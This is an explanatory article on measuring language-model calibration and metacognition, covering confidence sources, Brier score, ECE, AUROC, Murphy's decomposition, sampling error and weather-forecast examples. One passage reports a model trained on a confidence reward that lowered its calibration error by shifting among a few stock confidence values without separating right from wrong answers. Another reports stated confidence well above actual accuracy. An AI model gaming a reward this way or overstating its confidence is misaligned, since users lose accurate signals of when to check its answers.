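# How much evidence it takes to tell whether a language model knows what it knows

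## What it means for a model to know what it knows

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It nearly always gives a fluent answer to a factual question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. In the sense researchers measure, a model knows what it knows if its confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, is higher on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and if those numbers match how often it is right. A doctor could then rely on an answer with confidence 0.95 and look up one with 0.6. This definition only compares confidence with whether answers are correct, so it leaves open whether a model is conscious of anything.

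Psychologists study the same ability in people under the name metacognition. In a survey of the work on language models, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe the findings on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge as mixed. Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which can stand for at least four claims, in roughly rising order of strength:

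1. Information: confidence carries some information about correctness.
2. Calibration: the numbers mean what they say, so that about 80% of the answers at confidence 0.8 are right.
3. Resolution: the share of right answers differs enough between confidence levels for a user to act on the difference.
4. Own state: confidence reflects something about this particular model, and not just which questions look hard to anyone.

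### Questions, grades and confidence

Any test of these claims needs a list of questions, with a grade and a confidence for each answer. The grade yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the confidence cᵢ is a number from 0 to 1. The average grade is the base rate, the share of the model's answers that are right.

Both columns of numbers can contain errors. Software that grades by matching text may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and software can also record confidence incorrectly. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) reports discovering the second problem after publishing a first version of a study of 33 models. Each model had answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and had stated a confidence from 0 to 100. When the software found no confidence in a reply, it filled in 50. It did this 980 times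 for GPT-oss-120B, which made the model's confidence look almost useless. On the 518 replies where the software did find a confidence, the same model ranked near the top of the 33.

### Four sources of confidence

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" to illustrate a common kind of error, in which a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly answers G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers G12D. Suppose a model has just answered "KRAS G12C". There are four usual ways to assign a confidence to that answer, illustrated below with invented numbers.

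The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. A typical prompt requests the model's best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, and the model writes a number such as 0.95. This is called stated confidence, and it works with any model that can follow the instruction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the number in Gemma 3 27B and two other open models to a signal that forms just after the answer, before the model writes any confidence. That signal carries information beyond the token probabilities, so stated confidence seems to reflect more than how readily the model produced the answer.

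Token probability comes from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token as it writes. If the tokens "KRAS", "G12" and "C" had probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, their geometric mean is (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.80. Taking the mean keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed.

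Users of commercial models often cannot get token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Claude has never returned them and Gemini no longer does, so OpenAI's GPT models were the only one of the three families where a comparison was possible. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra returns an error message when users request them.

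Sampling agreement can be measured from the model's answers alone. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the replies by meaning. If seven replies give G12C and three give G12D, the agreement for G12C is 0.7. Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in the same group when each implies the other, then compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the replies. The entropy is zero when all replies agree and grows as they spread across groups. As its inventors acknowledge, the method can't detect a falsehood that the model learned from its training data, because the model will repeat it in every reply.

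A probe estimates a model's confidence from its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it reads a question. Researchers collect activations for many questions, along with the grades of the model's answers, and fit a small classifier, usually logistic regression: confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations and the fit determines the weights w and the constant b. For the sotorasib question the probe might return 0.55. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied their probes after the question and before the first token of the answer, and the probes still predicted correctness better than the models' own stated predictions did. Probes require access to the model's internals, and they show only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

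So the four sources can give one answer confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and the answer being right would not prove any of them wrong. Results for one source may not hold for another. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three of the four on the same questions and found that stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with sampling agreement and with the probes.

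### Scoring confidence

For example, a model might answer five questions with confidence 0.9, getting four right, and another five with confidence 0.5, getting two right.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between confidence and grade:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01, a wrong one at 0.9 scores 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 scores 0.25, so the ten answers average 0.21. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score at confidence c is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when c = p, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. A poor score can come from miscalibration or from a lack of resolution, so meteorologists split the score into parts.

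Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the match between the numbers and the results. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their mean confidence. In the example, mean confidence exceeds the share of right answers by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.1. A reliability diagram plots the same groups, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The two points in the example, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4), lie below it, which means the model is overconfident.

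AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the numbers themselves and looks at their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means chance. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration.

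Now compare a second model that also gets six of the ten right but has confidence 0.6 every time.

| Confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| always 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A model that always states its base rate, the share of questions it answers correctly, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user judge any single answer. It would still get the best possible ECE. AUROC measures only whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the stated confidence is too high or too low. None of the three scores shows whether the confidence comes from the model's own state.

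The constant forecast is also a useful baseline for real results, because its Brier score is the base rate times one minus the base rate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 76% of its answers and had a Brier score of 0.103, well under the 0.18 that a constant 0.76 would have scored. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 55% and scored 0.367, which is worse than the score of about 0.25 it would have had by stating 0.55 every time, so a user would have done better to ignore its confidence.

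### Standard error and the 95% confidence interval

All these scores come from a limited number of questions, and luck moves them. A fair coin flipped 100 times will usually miss 50 heads by a few. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss. For a share p from n independent trials it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which for the coin is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed share to 1.96 above it. Someone who saw 50 heads would report 0.40 to 0.60. The 95% describes the procedure: if many people repeated the experiment, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the coin's true rate. (This confidence is a statistician's term and has nothing to do with the model's.)

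By the same arithmetic, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.88. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, which is why the size of a test matters as much as its score. For measures without a simple formula, researchers often use the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new set of the same size from the graded answers, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this about a thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

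### What would count against each claim

An AUROC would count against the information claim if its whole interval were close to 0.5, though a wide interval around 0.5 would be inconclusive. Cacioli found an AUROC of 0.498, with narrow intervals, for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google. At the other end of the range, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.806. Most of the 33 models were clearly above chance, so the information claim is fairly safe for recent models on exam questions of this type.

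A model is poorly calibrated if the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is too large to be due to chance. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports 123 answers for which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90% or more. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. The standard error of that share is about 3.4 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 76% to 90%, far below 98.5%. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on some kinds of request. For one multilingual model tested in Portuguese, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on requests about dates and times, though part of that difference arises because smaller groups inflate ECE.

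Resolution fails if the share of right answers is about the same at every confidence level, or differs too little to change what a user would do. How large the difference must be depends on the use. An AUROC of 0.55 from many thousands of questions would establish that the model's confidence carries information about whether its answers are right, but would still be of little help to someone deciding which answers to check. Calibration can also improve without resolution improving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift between a few frequently used confidence values without separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

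The own-state claim needs a different kind of test, because a model can score well on all three measures even if the claim is false. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) distinguish information about the question from information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can score well using only the subject of each question. It can also gain from identifying yes-or-no questions, which a guesser gets right half the time. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a predictor that used only the difficulty of each question. They drew each difficulty d uniformly between 0 and 1, and made each answer right with probability 1 − d. A predictor that reported 1 − d, without using the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, slightly better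 than the best of Cacioli's 33 models.

An outside system that predicts the model's successes as well as the model does would count against the own-state claim, and several studies have found one. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. On factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question matched the probes of Ghosh and colleagues in 9 of 11 comparisons, although those probes predicted whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, not whether they were right. The pattern extends to behaviour in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a written record of another model's past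 behaviour predicted that model better than it predicted itself from the same record.

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations carry information specific to that model about whether it will answer correctly. On competition mathematics problems, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted its failures better than the problems' difficulty for human students did. The probes were therefore not just picking up how hard the problems are for people, but they may have been picking up how hard the problems are for language models in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this by predicting each model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But on about 80% of the factual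 questions the models were both right or both wrong, so information about one model's correctness also predicted the other's. Where they differed, probes on a model's own activations did better by about 5% on factual questions and no better in mathematics. Selecting these questions puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because whatever they indicate about that model's own success now favors the wrong prediction. The result is therefore better evidence that model-specific information exists than of how much there is, and it comes mainly from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

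## Rain forecasts: separating calibration from resolution

Weather forecasters put numbers on their confidence long before language models existed. In an early proposal from 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, argued that every forecast should carry a single number for its probability, as Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips recount in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). Rain is well suited to testing such probabilities because forecasters make the same kind of prediction day after day, and a rain gauge soon settles each one. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls the field unique in its very large sets of closely evaluated forecasts.

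Brier (1950) introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because he thought existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Squared error removes that temptation because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice today's. The paper's example has ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions. In today's units, the forecaster scored 0.095, while forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21.

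Brier also grouped 85 forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group's probability with how often it rained. The observed frequencies were related to the forecasts but did not match them, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Brier warned that even a close match would not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster commits to a probability near 0 or 1. The warning applies equally to language models. Some of the Weather Bureau's staff were disappointed to learn how rarely they could give probabilities that close to 0 or 1.

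By the 1970s American forecasters had a good record. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. Lichtenstein and colleagues also judged weather forecasters quite well calibrated, whereas people in most other experiments were overconfident. The forecasters' years of daily practice may explain the difference, but there was still little evidence on training.

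### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, which made it possible to measure both qualities that Brier had described. The derivation below uses the notation of a question-answering test, but it also applies to rain forecasts if "right" is taken to mean "it rained".

Suppose a model uses K different confidence levels. At level k it gives n_k answers with confidence c_k, and a share a_k of them are right. There are N answers in all, and the base rate is ā. For any single answer at level k,

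c_k − yᵢ = (c_k − a_k) + (a_k − yᵢ)

Square both sides and average over the answers at that level. The cross term, 2(c_k − a_k)(a_k − yᵢ), averages to zero because a_k is the mean of the grades yᵢ. The last term, (a_k − yᵢ)², averages to a_k(1 − a_k), which is the variance of a list of ones and zeros. So

mean squared error at level k = (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k)

The Brier score is the average of this over all levels, each weighted by its share of the answers, n_k/N. The second part can be rewritten. Its weighted average is ā − Σ (n_k/N) a_k², and the spread of the levels around the base rate is Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − ā)² = Σ (n_k/N) a_k² − ā². Adding the two gives ā(1 − ā), so the second part equals ā(1 − ā) minus the spread. Putting everything together:

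Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term has a misleading name, since a higher value means worse calibration. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. The resolution term lowers the score, and it grows as the share of right answers varies more between levels.

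The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. In meteorology it depends only on the weather, but on a question set it depends on how many questions the model can answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that for one kind of two-choice test it might be called "knowledge". This complicates comparisons between models, because a model that is right 95% of the time can get a Brier score of 0.0475 with no resolution, by always stating 0.95.

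The decomposition can also set a minimum for the reliability term when only the total score is published. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 in *ConfidenceBench*, including an uncertainty term of about 0.25. Since resolution cannot be negative, the reliability term must have been at least 0.12, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 35 percentage points (the square root of 0.12) between confidence and the share of right answers.

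### Two models that get 70 of 100 questions right

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A's confidence is 0.70 on every answer. Model B's confidence is 0.95 on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.65 on the other 50, of which 25 are right.

For B the shares of right answers are 0.90 and 0.50, so the terms are:

- reliability = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.50)² = 0.0125
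- resolution = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.70)² = 0.04
- uncertainty = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1825 |

B is worse calibrated than A but more useful. If a user has time to check only 50 of the 100 answers, they can check the ones B gave 0.65 and find 25 of the 30 errors. A's confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so the user would have to check 50 at random and would find about 15 errors.

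B's miscalibration can still do harm, depending on the user's threshold for accepting an answer. A user who requires at least a 92% chance that an answer is right would accept answers to which B assigns 0.95, although only 90% of them are right. For a user who requires at least 80%, the miscalibration makes no difference.

### Why recalibration cannot add resolution

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows how to calculate all three terms from ordinary Brier scores. The calculation uses three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, a recalibrated set in which the observed share a_k replaces each confidence c_k, and a set that always gives the base rate. For B, they score 0.1825, 0.17 and 0.21. Reliability is how much recalibrating lowers the score, 0.1825 − 0.17 = 0.0125. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the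 base rate, 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. Uncertainty is the base-rate score, 0.21.

Anyone who knew B's record could replace 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.65 with 0.50, and the reliability term would drop to zero. The resolution term would stay at 0.04, because its formula uses only the group sizes n_k and the shares a_k, not the confidences c_k. Relabeling keeps the same answers in the same groups unless two groups get the same label and merge, in which case resolution stays the same or falls. Relabeling cannot help A, because any rule that converts 0.70 into another number gives every answer that number.

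Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves more generally that a forecast computed from another has no more resolution than the original under any strictly proper score (one that, like Brier's, has its best expected value only at the true probability). Zhu and Ebert give the practical rule that meteorologists can always correct reliability statistically, but cannot improve resolution by correcting forecasts to match past observations. Improving resolution requires new information that separates answers with the same confidence. For a language model, that information might come from agreement among sampled answers or from a probe.

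This makes poor resolution the more serious fault. Poor calibration is easy to correct if the model misstates its confidence in a consistent way, though a correction learned on one type of question may fail on another. Estimating the correction also takes data, and the 0.17 for B assumes that its 100 graded answers are enough to determine the corrections exactly.

### Bias in the measured terms

Lichtenstein and colleagues noted in 1976 that nobody knew how the available measures of calibration behaved in limited samples. The reliability term has a predictable upward bias. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will nearly always get a reliability term above zero, because the observed shares differ from the true probabilities by chance, and squaring makes differences in either direction positive.

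The size of the effect follows from the standard error. Suppose that the n_k answers at level k each have probability p_k of being right, independently, and that the forecaster states exactly p_k. The observed share a_k then has mean p_k and variance p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k, so the expected value of (p_k − a_k)² is p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k. The reliability term multiplies this by n_k/N and adds up the levels:

expected reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k = (1/N) Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

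The group sizes n_k cancel, so the result depends on the total number of answers and on the number and position of the levels. With ten levels at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the sum is 1.675. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore average a reliability term of 0.017 on 100 answers, which is more than B's 0.0125, and 0.0017 on 1,000. With only B's two levels, 0.95 and 0.65, the average on 100 answers would be 0.0028. A reliability term is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of answers and the levels used. ECE rises in small samples for the same reason.

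A miscalibrated forecaster gets the same surplus on top of the real miscalibration. Chance variation in the a_k also spreads them apart, which usually inflates the resolution term. In the extreme case, which can easily happen with token probabilities, every answer has a different confidence, so each level contains one answer and each a_k is 0 or 1. The "recalibrated" forecasts are then perfect, and the measured resolution equals the whole uncertainty term, even if the confidences carry no information.

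Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, worked out the direction of each bias. The standard formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. Their correction uses two quantities:

s = (1/N) Σ n_k a_k(1 − a_k)/(n_k − 1)

t = ā(1 − ā)/(N − 1)

The sum in s covers only levels with at least two answers. The corrected terms are reliability − s, resolution − s + t, and uncertainty + t, and they still combine to give the same Brier score. For B, s is 0.0035 and t is 0.0021, so its reliability falls from 0.0125 to 0.0090 and its resolution from 0.040 to 0.039.

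The correction reduces the biases but does not remove them, and Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition can be free of bias. For example, if a level has only one answer and it is right, almost any probability is compatible with it, so it gives no estimate of p_k(1 − p_k), the quantity to subtract. The corrected terms can also take impossible values. Model A's reliability becomes −0.002, although a squared gap cannot be negative. Siegert's later modification applies the correction only as far as every term stays within its possible range, so Model A gets no correction.

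Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) concludes that the uncorrected terms give too optimistic an idea of the score that recalibrated forecasts could reach. B's recalibrated score of 0.17 is an example. The corrections to 0.90 and 0.50 fit these 100 answers, including the effects of luck, so they would be slightly wrong on new questions. The same formulas give an expected score of about 0.177 on those questions. Recalibrating would then gain about 0.0055, less than half of the apparent 0.0125.

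### How much the terms vary by luck

Bias is the average error over many repetitions of a test, but a researcher usually runs the test only once, and that result may be far from the average. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives approximate formulas for the variance of each term and checks them on an artificial forecaster with a known fault. The event to be forecast has one of six equally likely probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.55. The forecaster gives the true probability unless it is 0.55, in which case it gives 1.

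This one fault produces a true reliability term of 0.034. That is larger than the true resolution of 0.029, so the forecaster would have done better by always stating the base rate, even though it is exactly right five times out of six. Siegert simulated 250 forecasts and measured the terms, then repeated this 100 times. The standard reliability term was too high by 0.003 on average, and its standard deviation across repetitions was 0.012. Ferro and Fricker's correction removed more than half of the bias but left the standard deviation almost unchanged. With 250 forecasts, chance caused much more error than bias did. Error bars of two standard deviations, computed from Siegert's formulas, contained the true value in 91 to 97 of the 100 repetitions, close to the expected 95.

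For B, the formulas give standard deviations of 0.011 for reliability and 0.016 for resolution. The measured reliability of 0.0125 is only about one standard deviation above zero, while the resolution of 0.04 is more than two. Comparing B's accuracy in the two groups directly gives even stronger evidence of resolution. B was right on 90% of one group and 50% of the other, a difference of 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 8. So 100 questions are more than enough to show that B's confidence separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, but too few to tell whether B is well calibrated.

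Siegert's application to real weather shows that even ten years of daily forecasts can leave doubt about whether a model is miscalibrated. A simple statistical model, fitted to data from the 1980s, forecast whether the next day's maximum temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above normal for the season. Siegert tested it on every day of the 1990s, more than 3,000 forecasts. The corrected reliability term was 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so the test did not show whether the model was miscalibrated. It did rule out a large miscalibration, since two standard deviations above the estimate is 0.0013, which corresponds to a typical gap of less than 4 percentage points between the forecast probability and the observed frequency. The resolution term was clearly above zero, at 0.054, give or take 0.007.

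### Consistency bars

A reliability term condenses the whole diagram into one number, so it does not show which confidence levels are off. On the diagram itself, points always miss the diagonal by some amount, and the reader needs to know how large a miss luck can explain. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, answered this with consistency bars, which mark the range where each point would probably fall if the forecasts were reliable. A simple version for a language model works like this:

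1. Keep the model's list of confidences and discard the grades.
2. Simulate a new grade for each answer: right with probability equal to its confidence, wrong otherwise. The simulated model is perfectly calibrated by construction.
3. Sort the answers into the same groups as before and compute the share of right answers in each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
5. For each group, draw a bar over the middle 95% of the simulated shares, and plot the observed share beside it.

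For B, the binomial distribution can replace the simulation. If B's answers at 0.95 had a 95% chance of being right, the bar would run from 44 to 50 right answers out of 50, and the observed 45 is inside it. At 0.65 the bar would run from 26 to 39, and the observed 25 is just outside it. So there is some evidence that B is overconfident in its lower group, but none in its upper group, where the data also fit perfect calibration.

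Each bar applies to one group. With ten groups and 95% bars, the chance that a perfectly calibrated model has at least one point outside its bar can be as high as 40%, so a single stray point is weak evidence of miscalibration. A point inside its bar doesn't prove calibration either, because small groups have long bars.

### Replacing bins with a monotone fit

B has only two confidence levels, so B's forecasts fall into two groups. Many forecasts take dozens or hundreds of values, so researchers usually bin them. The terms calculated from the bins no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. In Siegert's Dresden example, they came to 0.0875, while the actual score was 0.0868.

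The more serious problem is that the result depends on the bins, so a researcher who is free to choose them can determine the conclusion, even unintentionally. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts are not much more stable, mainly because many forecasts can fall exactly on the boundary between two bins.

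Their alternative makes one assumption, that a higher forecast never goes with a lower chance of the event. It then finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes, using a procedure from the 1950s called pool-adjacent-violators. Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of five confidence levels:

| Confidence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
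| Monotone fit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

From left to right, the share falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which violates the assumption. The procedure pools those two levels, giving 13 right out of 20, or 0.65. The next share, 0.5, is lower than 0.65, so the procedure adds that level to the pool, giving 18 right out of 30, or 0.6. The shares now never fall, so the procedure stops. On the diagram, the pooled levels form a horizontal segment, which acts as a bin whose boundaries are set by the data.

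The fitted values then serve as the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's three-score version of the decomposition. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the resulting terms miscalibration and discrimination, which correspond to reliability and resolution. Neither term is ever negative, and the decomposition is always exact. In the example, Murphy's formulas give 0.022 for both reliability and resolution, while the monotone fit gives 0.018 for both. Murphy's terms are larger because they include the fall from 0.7 to 0.5, which the monotone fit smooths out as chance variation.

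In simulations, the monotone fit estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning rule tried, at every sample size, except when the true curve was almost flat. With a fixed number of bins, the errors generally do not shrink to zero even with unlimited data, whereas the monotone fit always improves with more data. Halving its typical error takes four times as many answers if the forecasts take a few fixed values, as the stated confidence of language models often does, and eight times as many if they vary continuously.

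The assumption that the curve never falls is reasonable for weather forecasts, where practitioners routinely dismiss falling curves as artefacts. It is less safe for a language model, which could be most confident on the questions where it has learned a popular falsehood. The monotone fit would hide such a reversal by flattening it, so the raw shares are worth checking too.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also adapted Bröcker and Smith's resampling method to their curve. Simulating grades from the original forecasts gives a consistency band around the diagonal, as before, which helps to judge whether a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated. Simulating them from the fitted values instead gives a confidence band around the curve, which indicates where the true curve could be and therefore how far off the forecaster might be.

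### Ninety-two days in Niamey

Their main example is rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. Each forecast gave the probability of rain one day ahead, and there were 92 days. Three forecasters competed at first:

- the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a world-leading system that runs 52 simulations of the atmosphere;
- a climatology, a reference forecast from past weather records;
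- a logistic regression, a purely statistical model.

The paper adds a fourth forecast, a statistically corrected version of the ensemble. Its diagram is the one that changed so much when the number of bins went from 9 to 10 to 11.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
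| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The uncertainty term is 0.244 for all four because they were scored on the same weather. The raw ensemble's score was worse than 0.244, so a constant forecast of the season's rain frequency would have beaten it. The problem was its calibration. When the ensemble gave probabilities between about 40% and 81%, it rained on 48% of days, and when it gave between about 17% and 38%, it rained on 12.5%. But its discrimination was higher than that of the climatology and of its own corrected version. Like model B, it gave probabilities that were informative but poorly scaled. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration and, as expected, did not raise the discrimination.

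Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show some miscalibration by chance. With ten levels spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, the formula for such a forecaster gives an average of 1.675/92 ≈ 0.018. This is only a rough guide, because the groups in the monotone fit depend on the data, but the ensemble's 0.066 is far above it and the other three values are close to it. Ninety-two days are therefore enough to reveal the ensemble's large errors of scale, but not to tell whether the other three are calibrated. The difference between 0.017 and 0.018 is not meaningful.

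Discrimination needs a similar check, because a monotone fit follows any accidental rise in the data. If a forecaster had no information and gave 92 different values, the average discrimination term would be (0.244/92) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/92), or about 0.011, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Logistic regression scored 0.056, more than four standard deviations above that average, so its forecasts clearly contained information about which days would be wet. The corrected ensemble scored 0.030, only about two standard deviations above the average.

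Ranking the forecasters is harder than showing that one of them has some information. The corrected ensemble and the logistic regression differ by 0.026 in discrimination. For B, a single resolution term computed from 100 answers had a standard deviation of 0.016. Comparing forecasters on the same days cancels some of the luck, but neighbouring days have similar weather, so the 92 days carry less information than 92 independent ones would. Better support for the statistical approach comes from the study that supplied the data, in which Vogel and colleagues found that statistical forecasts beat global weather models across northern tropical Africa.

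## The 2022 study that said models mostly know what they know

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did much to spread the idea that language models know what they know. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested four of its early models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models date from before ChatGPT, and nearly all the experiments used pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had no further training as assistants. The results may therefore not hold for today's chatbots. Researchers still use the paper's two measures of confidence, P(True) and P(IK).

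### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

The first experiments used token probability. The prompt labeled each answer option with a letter, and the researchers read off the probability the model assigned to each letter. They tested the models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection, as well as MMLU and several other sets. The largest model was well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of a few solved examples to the prompt.

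When "none of the above" replaced the last option, the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell considerably. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options with each other, but with "none of the above" it has to judge whether each option is right on its own. Good calibration on the standard format is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell whether a given answer is right.

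### P(True): rating a proposed answer

To measure P(True), the model first answers an open question. It then gets a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The second prompt doesn't indicate that the model wrote the answer itself.

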